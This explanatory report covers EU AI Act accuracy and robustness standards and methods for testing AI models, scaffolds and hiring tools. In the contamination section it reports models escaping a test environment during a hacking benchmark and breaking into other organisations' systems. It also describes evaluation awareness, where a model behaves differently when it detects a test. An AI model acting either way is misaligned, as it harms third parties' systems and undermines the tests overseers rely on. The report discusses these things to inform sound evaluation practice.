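The numbering of the standards can mislead readers of older work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, call prEN 18229-2 the accuracy and robustness standard, as did an earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 2 as the transparency standard. DIN still sells the 2026 draft of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes a document about transparency.

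The work is also late. The Commission asked for all the standards by 31 August 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts and a shortened approval procedure, intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public consultation to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would have to enter public consultation by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite them before the duties start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend it.

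### What a standard can settle

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy standard is planned to contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". The European Commission allows standards to specify a process instead of a technical result, but where applicable they must include testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria.

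A process standard of this kind could still require the hiring company to justify each metric by the harm that errors cause, report sensitivity and specificity separately, and list the changes it tested the tool against. An auditor could check all of that, but the standard could not determine how many suitable applicants the tool may miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to leave such choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They point out that European standards bodies typically avoid hard normative questions, and that researchers do not generally agree on acceptable error rates.

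This creates a risk for enforcement. A provider that follows every step of a cited standard but sets a low minimum may still benefit from the presumption of conformity, and an authority would have to prove that the level was inappropriate. How serious the risk is will depend on which parts of Article 15 the finished standard covers.

The standards bodies, which are private organisations, may also end up making some of these judgements. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) noted that these bodies would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical matters. A non-governmental organisation had complained that the Commission was doing too little to keep the process transparent and inclusive. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25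 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urges more openness in how the standards bodies work.

There are good reasons for the Act to leave the level open. Software that replaces a dermatologist needs a stricter sensitivity requirement than a triage tool does. Holding both to the stricter requirement could keep a useful triage tool off the market, but it would be dangerous to relax the requirement for the replacement software. Any fixed number would also become outdated as the technology improved. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. The drawback of leaving the level open is that providers, which have a commercial interest in passing,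 make the first judgement, and authorities need enough expertise to challenge it.

*Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards that set shared principles and field-specific standards that list the changes to test for. It also proposes a public repository of methods, open to contributions from providers, to keep the guidance up to date. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards would give explicit guidance on the normative choices. The two positions are compatible, because a standard for chest X-ray software could require a test on patients from another country without specifying how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

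## What can a test of the model alone show?

Once a provider has chosen its metrics and minimum scores, the easiest thing to measure is the model by itself. A model test can support a precise but narrow claim about how often one version of the model, under fixed settings, gives correct outputs on cases like those in the test set.

### The case for testing the model

Model tests are repeatable. The hiring company can run the same 1,000 CVs through its language model before and after the developer updates it, with the same prompt and settings, and see which scores changed. A live trial doesn't allow this, because the applicants, vacancies and recruiters change from month to month.

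Repeatability also lets evaluators isolate causes. If two runs differ only in the model, the model caused any difference in results too large to be chance. If the company replaces the model and the document parser in the same week and the finished tool gets worse, it can't tell from the tool's results alone which change was responsible.

Model tests are also cheap, and errors made during them harm nobody. They can cover rare cases that would take years to collect in use. In the earlier melanoma example, 20 people in 10,000 had the disease, so a clinic would have to screen about 500,000 people to encounter 1,000 melanomas. A developer might instead assemble 1,000 melanoma images from hospital archives.

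One team can run the same test on many models. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the AI Act's requirements into technical ones, matched them with public benchmarks and ran the resulting suite on 12 language models. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety. A company could use such results to shorten its list of candidates, but they are weaker evidence of compliance with Article 15, because its requirements apply to high-risk systems and the suite tests only the model. Guldimann and colleagues also found some of the available benchmarks, such as those for privacy, "simplistic and brittle".

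Above all, a model test can rule out a bad model before anyone builds a system around it. Suppose no score threshold lets the model meet the hiring company's minimums of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, even on clean text. The model will probably do worse in the finished tool, where the text is messier. A better prompt, several model calls or an attentive recruiter might make up for the weakness, but the company would have to demonstrate this on the whole tool. Passing the model test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the tool's other components can add errors.

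### How precise is a test score?

Suppose a model gives the correct output for 940 of 1,000 test cases, a statistical accuracy of 94%. With another 1,000 cases from the same source, luck alone might have produced 930 or 950. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If p is the measured share of correct outputs and n is the number of independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p:

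1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The interval therefore runs from about 92.5% to 95.5%. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true accuracy. Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

Sensitivity has a wider interval because only the true cases count towards it. If 100 of the 1,000 test applicants are suitable and the model finds 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, plus or minus about 6 points. The lower end is 84%, so the company can't be confident of meeting its 85% minimum. Figures for smaller groups, such as suitable applicants over 50, are even less certain.

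The formula breaks down when a model makes no errors at all, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Suppose the tester is looking for one serious error, such as giving a blank CV full marks, and never sees it in n cases. If the true rate of this error is q, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

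For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with no failures in 1,000 cases could still fail in up to about 0.3% of cases, or 600 times a year in a tool that scores 200,000 applicants a year. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 cases without a failure.

Both calculations assume that the test cases are independent and that future cases resemble them. If the company made its 1,000 CVs by slightly varying 100 originals, it has much less evidence than the formula implies. The interval also covers only random sampling error. With 100,000 CVs from software engineers, it would shrink to about 0.15 points either side, but the score might still be quite wrong for nurses. A large sample also doesn't correct bad labels. If the people who labelled the CVs undervalued career changers, a model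 that does the same will score well.

### When the mix of cases changes

A declared figure can mislead even if the model handles each kind of case as well as it did in testing. Suppose a model that marks suspected disease on scans has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The provider tests it on hospital patients, 10% of whom have the disease, and a customer then uses it to screen a population in which 2% do. The results for every 1,000 people are as follows.

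| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |
| Statistical accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls from about 67% to 27% because there are far fewer ill people to find and slightly more healthy people to flag by mistake. Statistical accuracy rises slightly, so tracking it would not reveal the drop in precision.

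If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, there is an easy remedy. The provider declares both, and the deployer calculates precision from its own prevalence (the share of people who have the condition):

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

They may not stay constant, though. Hospital patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to spot, so sensitivity could be lower in screening. A model test can measure this only if the tester has labelled scans from a screening programme.

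### Corrupted and adversarial inputs

The most detailed international guidance on testing robustness is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language systems. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), divides the methods into statistical methods, which measure performance on a dataset; formal methods, which prove a mathematical property; and empirical methods, which rely on trials and expert judgement. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, and Part 3, a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026.

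According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the EU standards bodies had adopted Part 1 by late 2025 but not Part 2. Following the series gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the provider can cite it as a recognised method in its technical documentation.

Under the draft of Part 3, a tester first describes the range of inputs the system should handle (its domain) and the disturbances likely to occur, such as electrical interference in heart recordings, bad weather in images and background noise in speech. The tester then sets the largest acceptable drop in performance, runs the same test on normal and disturbed data, and compares the results. The draft requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. For example, a hiring model might handle CVs with either spelling mistakes or missing dates but fail on a CV with both.

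The draft treats inputs outside the intended domain separately. For a system built to recognise the German spoken in Germany, background noise is part of the domain but Austrian German is not. A change in the mix of familiar inputs also counts as outside the domain. If the provider tested the system on equal numbers of men and women but 80% of its users are men, the observed performance may differ from the declared performance.

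Some robustness tests need no labels. A tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text, run the model on both versions and count how often the output changes. This suits hiring tools, for which reliable labels are hard to get. But a model that gave every applicant a score of 50 would pass, so the tester has to measure accuracy too.

All these tests cover only the disturbances somebody thought to include. Part 1 warns that the variety of inputs used in testing is "unlikely to be large enough" to guarantee anything about performance.

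In an adversarial test, software searches for inputs that make the model fail, so the tester doesn't have to think of them. The software often calculates which small changes to the input would increase the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and reduces the total change whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. The tester then reports how often the model errs when an attacker may change each input by up to that limit. Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its language model may not have.

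A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an unsuccessful attack shows only that this particular attack found none. Many defences that seemed robust to the known attacks later failed against stronger ones.

### Proofs of robustness

Formal methods are meant to remove this dependence on the attacker's skill. In an example from ISO/IEC's Part 2, a network labels an image "car", and the tester asks whether changing any one pixel could change the label. A formal method may prove that no such change exists, find one, or reach no conclusion. The main obstacle is the size of the network. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that methods that always reach a conclusion did not scale beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the numbers that a network calculates internally for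 each input.

Cohen and colleagues worked with randomised smoothing, which can give guarantees for much larger models. It takes an image, makes many copies, and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original model classifies each noisy copy, and the smoothed model returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer then cannot change under any alteration of the image smaller than

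R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of an alteration is its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each pixel value ranges from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of a scan come out as "tumour" and 10% as "no tumour". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by 64% of the full range, or 1,000 values by about 2% each, and the answer would stay the same.

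The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of the altered scan largely overlap with those of the original. In the worst case, an alteration of size s reduces the share of "tumour" votes from 90% to Φ(1.28 − s/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. When s is 0.64, the expression in brackets is zero and the share falls to 50%, so the answer could flip.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. More noise can extend the radius, but it also obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For a radius of 0.5, their best model classified 67% of ordinary images correctly, and for 49% of images it was both correct and provably stable. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. These results are from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off but not the current limits.

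The guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty, because testers estimate pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies. It also applies only to the smoothed model, so if a provider certifies that model but supplies the original one to save computing, its customers get no guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, the model's stable answer may be wrong.

Many ordinary changes fall outside the radius. If every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image were brightened by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, no one would notice. But the change has a size of about 1.5, more than twice the certified radius in the example. The model's prediction would probably stay the same, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A rotated scan or images from a new machine can differ from the original by far more. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*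 (2022) describes extensions that certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results for randomised smoothing. Even with a better-shaped region, the certificate covers only alterations to a given input, not how well the model will do on patients from another country.

### Can theory predict performance on new data?

A provider might hope to calculate at least a worst case for data unlike its test set. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for models that give yes-or-no answers. They call the data on which testers know the model's error the source (S) and the data it meets later the target (T). In simplified form, the bound is:

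error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs are. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single model of the same type could achieve.

A provider can estimate d without labels by training a second model to tell source cases from target cases. The value of d is 0 if the second model does no better than guessing, and 2, the maximum, if it separates the cases perfectly. Suppose the hiring model has an error rate of 6% on engineers' CVs, and a second model can tell engineers' CVs from nurses' CVs 70% of the time. Then ½d is at least 0.4, and the upper bound on the error rate for nurses' CVs is at least 46%, barely better than guessing. CVs from two professions are probably much easier to tell apart than that, in which case the bound gives no information.

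Calculating d exactly is harder still because it requires finding the best possible separating model of a particular type. Ben-David and colleagues note that this is computationally intractable for most reasonable types. They use approximations instead, which can be informative in practice. But a separator that isn't the best makes the two datasets look more alike than they are, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

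The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from a limited sample:

4 × √((2D × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

In this term, m is the number of unlabelled cases from each dataset, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of cases for which models of that type can fit every possible set of labels. With a modest D of 1,000, 100,000 cases from each dataset and a δ of 5%, the term comes to about 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative even at this D, and large neural networks have a far higher D.

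The remaining term, λ, depends on the correct answers for the target data, which a provider usually lacks before release. If two employers receive identical CVs but disagree about who is suitable in 20% of cases, d is 0 because the inputs are the same. But no model can agree with both employers on the disputed CVs, so λ is at least 20%, and comparing unlabelled CVs would never reveal it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that making the inputs more similar may not be enough if no model does well on both datasets. A provider with enough labelled target cases to estimate λ could measure its model's error on them directly.

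The theorem still helps with planning tests. A score carries over to new data if the inputs are similar and the same rule determines what counts as correct, and a provider can investigate both conditions even when it can't calculate the bound.

### When the model has seen the test

A test score also loses its meaning if the model's training data included the answers. Researchers call this contamination. It is a particular problem for language models because developers train them on huge amounts of text and often keep the details secret.

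In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much exposure can raise a score. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values. Only an invented record linked a task to the correct value, so a model without the record had to guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the records for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Without the record, accuracy was about 25%, as expected. Exposure raised it by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points across two open models and two programming languages. The effect persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a leaked test does not remove the leak's effect on scores.

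Singh repeated each training record 32 times and designed tasks that no amount of ability could solve, so these figures are not estimates for real benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a result closer to ordinary testing. A small open model trained on ordinary examples plus three copies of six public benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model trained only on ordinary examples. The contamination was deliberate, so the experiment shows how large the distortion can be but not how often it happens.

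*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping the test set private closes only one of five routes to contamination. The table applies the paper's categories to a test of the hiring model.

| Type | How it could happen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test CVs and their labels are in the training data | Keep the test set private |
| Derivative | The training data include the public profiles from which testers wrote the CVs | Check where the material came from |
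| Temporal | News articles in the training data reveal whom the employer later appointed | Use decisions made after the model's training data end |
| Distributional | The CVs are new but follow a pattern the model knows very well | Change names and other irrelevant details, then compare scores |
| Acquired | The model finds the answers during the test, for example online | Cut off access and review the logs |

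Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, including evaluation papers and documents released by AI organisations. No document addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about whether a checklist item applied, so the more detailed disclosure rates are uncertain.

Cutting off access can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, when they escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. A model that only reads a CV and returns a number could not do this, but one that can search the web for information about applicants might come across the test answers.

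A model could also distort a test without seeing any answers, if it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Angulo and colleagues leave it out of their five types because no answer leaks, but they regard it as a similar threat to measurement. It would undermine the assumption behind the confidence interval even if the testers drew their cases from the right population, because the model would treat the same CV differently in use. Adding more cases with the same telltale signs would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

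The hiring company can reduce this risk by removing signs that it is a test. It can use real file formats and its normal prompt, and avoid neat batches of obviously invented applicants. It can also mix test CVs into ordinary traffic and compare their scores with those from the separate test, but this requires running the model inside the working tool.

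## How much do results change when software is built around the model?

The hiring company's language model can give different results when it runs inside the working tool, because the company's software determines what text reaches the model, how many calls the task takes and what form the answer has. To isolate this effect, researchers give the same model the same questions directly and then through a scaffold, which is software that takes the model through the task in steps.

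### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six language models from six companies on four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 scored responses. Gringras published the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which left less room to choose an analysis to suit the results.

Each model answered largely the same questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model received the question in a single call. In ReAct, it could reason and use simple tools for up to five rounds. In the critic configuration, a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy could then revise its answer once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls, known as workers, answered them, and a final call combined their answers.

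The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. On the first three, software scored the model's multiple-choice answers against an answer key, so "safety" in this study is closer to statistical accuracy than the word suggests.

Across all models and benchmarks, the share of safe responses was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as practically equivalent. The 90% confidence intervals for the effects of ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3 points) and the critic (−1.4 to −0.3 points) fell within that margin. Map-reduce fell well outside it, lowering measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure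 in every 14 responses.

Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Even with so small a share, a scaffold can cause one extra failure in 14. The share is small mainly because single responses vary so much. Each response is either safe or not, so if a share p is safe, the variance is p(1 − p). About 73.7% of responses were safe overall, which gives a variance of 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.194. The four averages above have a variance of about 0.0009, or roughly 0.4% of that.

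The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives each model's share of safe responses with direct calls and the percentage-point change under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
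| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The figures for Gemini leave out sycophancy, where the other five models differed most. Under map-reduce, the share of cases in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%. On the same questions, Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average for the five models moved by only 0.4 points.

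Even the critic, which passed the equivalence test, had a large effect on one type of question. When a BBQ passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. The critic raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but cut it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contains the answer.

Another experiment suggests that the wording of the review instructions matters more than the number of calls. Gringras ran four-call chains that differed only in how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. With minimal instructions, no model's accuracy on BBQ changed by more than 4 points from its direct result. With the most insistent instructions, all six models lost accuracy, from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. They more often answered that the question couldn't be settled, even when the passage gave the answer. Gringras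 did not run the planned significance tests on these results. Still, a hiring company that adds a "check for bias" step should test whether the tool starts to overlook qualifications that are plainly stated in the CV.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Gringras traced the failure in map-reduce by recording the text each call received. Of the 150 questions that entered the splitting step, 75 contained answer options, but the sub-questions the model then wrote almost never did. Options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third, so the workers nearly always answered open-ended questions. The final call received the original question and its options, but also the answers that workers had produced without them.

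To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and ran 200 cases on five models. Opus had given 189 safe responses with direct calls and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. Missing options are therefore a good explanation for most of the loss in only some of the models. The added note may also account for some of the recovery.

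The effect also depends on how a developer builds the scaffold. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for language-model software, lowered it by 4 points. In the LangChain version, the workers also received the original question. A provider can't infer the effect of its own scaffold from results for another scaffold with the same name.

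A hiring tool could lose information in the same way. Suppose it splits a CV into education, experience and skills and sends each part to a separate model call. If the call that assesses experience doesn't include the job description, the model may rate ten years in retail the same for a nursing job as for a shop manager job. The company could detect this without labelled data by logging what each call receives.

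The study's benchmarks test proxies such as bias and sycophancy, not how well a system performs a high-risk task. Gringras is the sole author and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that model, but nobody has yet repeated the study with independently built software. The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with real tools, because the model had only a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching its own prompt, and it used them in about a quarter of cases.

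### The same question in two formats

Because the options had been lost, Gringras tested how much the format of a question matters by itself. Five models answered 220 matched questions, once by choosing from multiple-choice options and once by writing their own answers. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
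|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the format changed the score by about 5 to 20 points. The scoring and the task changed too, so this gap does not mean that the models became less biased or sycophantic when the answer options were removed, and neither score is the model's true level. Software read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the free-text answers. A slightly lenient judge would produce part of the gap. Answer options also let a model recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced unaided, or pick a tempting wrong one.

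The format can even reverse a ranking. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus in multiple-choice form (57.1% to 42.1%) but lower in open-ended form (60.0% to 75.0%). A company building a tool to write free-text assessments could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on multiple-choice scores.

In hiring, the equivalent choice is the form of judgement the tool requests. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, prepared 210 CVs for 14 jobs with known differences in qualifications. Four language models assessed the CVs in six ways, including pass or fail, a numerical score, a comparison of two candidates and a full ranking. Numerical scores generally separated the better-qualified candidates more reliably than pass-or-fail decisions. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the CVs significantly changed which candidate they chose. The tool in the running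 example requests a score from 0 to 100, so a test in which the model picks the better of two CVs would be weak evidence about the tool.

### Does the scaffold change accuracy on real tasks?

Scaffolds can matter more when a model has to search, open files and carry out many steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points. That figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points.

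Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this, so a provider can't assume that its software will matter less with a better model. Part of the gap between scaffolds may come from their tools rather than how they organise the work, because the simplest scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They ran five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The model explained 58% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold 12%, particular pairings of model and scaffold another 12%, and variation between repeated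 runs the remaining 18%. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before calculating these shares, which removes much of the noise in single outcomes, so their 12% for the scaffold is not comparable with Gringras's 0.5%.

Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the system gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds across ten combinations of model and task type, with calculation and fact-finding as the two task types. In eight combinations, scores on the questions that every scaffold answered differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. With one model, one scaffold hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. A provider that reports accuracy only on completed cases would miss such failures.

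Results vary widely across other studies. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised benchmark of programming tasks, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve several languages, the scaffold's effect on accuracy differed by model. GLM-5.1 completed between 78.1% and 79.0% of tasks in all four scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8% to 92.3%. Which of the two models scored higher therefore depended on the scaffold.

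How well a ranking of models carries over from one scaffold to another also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated the agreement between rankings under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one about using websites, although the second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

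### Retrieval and chains of steps

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on ten sets of medical questions with four search methods and four document collections. The best retrieval set-up usually changed the score by only one or two points, and the choice of model mattered much more. Retrieval sometimes lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. A small Llama model averaged 82.8% without it and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the collection.

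In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check each stage of a conventional retrieval system on 200 questions to find out where such losses arise. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factually correct fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, lost 5.0 points on a separate set of published clinical cases. Better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of that loss.

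A provider might try to predict the accuracy of such a system from the accuracy of its steps. Suppose a clinical tool retrieves the right passage in 95% of cases. Given the right passage, the model answers correctly in 94% of cases, and given a correct answer, the software that parses the response extracts it properly in 99%. The chance that all three steps succeed is

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.99 ≈ 0.884

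The tool is therefore right in about 88% of cases, even though each step succeeds at least 94% of the time. Longer chains lose more accuracy. If a task takes 20 steps, and each has a 99% chance of success when all earlier steps have succeeded, the task succeeds only about 82% of the time.

As with the hiring tool's parser and model, multiplying the rates is valid only if the provider measures each one on cases where the earlier steps succeeded. If the provider knows only each step's overall success rate on the same set of cases, the chance that all three succeed could be from 88% to 94%. It is 88% if the errors (5%, 6% and 1%) all fall on different cases, and 94% if the retrieval and parsing errors fall only on cases that the model also gets wrong.

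The calculation also assumes that a failed retrieval always leads to a wrong answer. If the model still answered correctly from memory in 60% of those cases, the total would rise by 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.99, or about 3 points, to roughly 91%. This kind of recovery occurred in Kim and colleagues' study, where the retrieved passages covered only 40.7% of the facts that the experts considered essential, but GPT-4o supplied 56.4% of the essential facts that retrieval had missed. Without retrieval, it had supplied 58.1% of those same facts, so the irrelevant passages may have caused it to leave out some facts it would otherwise have included. Testing the search engine and the model separately would not have measured that interaction.

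### What carries over to the finished system

Models that perform well on their own tend to perform well inside software. The choice of model affected results more than the scaffold did in Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, and more than retrieval did in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study. If the software gives the model the whole task and requires the same kind of answer as the evaluation, the model's score is a reasonable first estimate of the system's score.

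That estimate can't replace a test of the particular configuration, even before equipment faults and human users come into play. The provider has to measure the combination of model, prompt, scaffold, retrieval and answer format that it will supply. The most informative design is a paired one, in which the hiring company runs the same labelled CVs through the model directly and through the finished tool. If a share d of the results changes between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately √(d/n) for n CVs. In Gringras's paired comparisons, d was about 15%. At that rate, the company would need about 1,400 CVs to estimate the difference to within 2 points either way:

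n ≈ 1.96² × 0.148 / 0.02² ≈ 1,400

The company should also check which individual results changed. In Gringras's study, map-reduce changed the average score on a control set of factual questions about AI by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Two configurations of a hiring tool can therefore have similar average accuracy and still disagree about individual applicants, as two equally accurate models can.

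Kim and colleagues recommend repeating this comparison whenever the model, search method, document collection or intended use changes. For the hiring company, that includes updates to the model by its developer, even if the company hasn't changed its own software.

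## How does the surrounding infrastructure help or harm performance?

A tool's results depend partly on infrastructure, meaning the pipelines that prepare data for the model and the servers that run it. Changes to this infrastructure can therefore change the results even when the model and the tool's own software stay the same. Faults in it can make a good model perform badly, but well-designed infrastructure can catch some of the model's mistakes before they affect anyone.

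### When live data differ from training data

Developers train a model on stored data, but once in use it receives live data, which a separate pipeline may prepare differently. Engineers call this mismatch training–serving skew. Suppose a company trains a model to score job applicants, using work histories measured in months, but the live pipeline supplies them in years. The model would then score an applicant with ten years of experience as if they had ten months. It would still perform well when tested on the stored data.

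*USDB* (2026), which describes a ByteDance storage system for recommendations, reports that models often improved in offline tests but then did worse in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. A main cause was that user histories in the training data differed from those available in live use. For example, a record of a watched video may arrive hours late, so the stored history can contain information that the live model didn't have. ByteDance's engineers now save the most recent actions as the live model received them and rebuild the rest from stored history.

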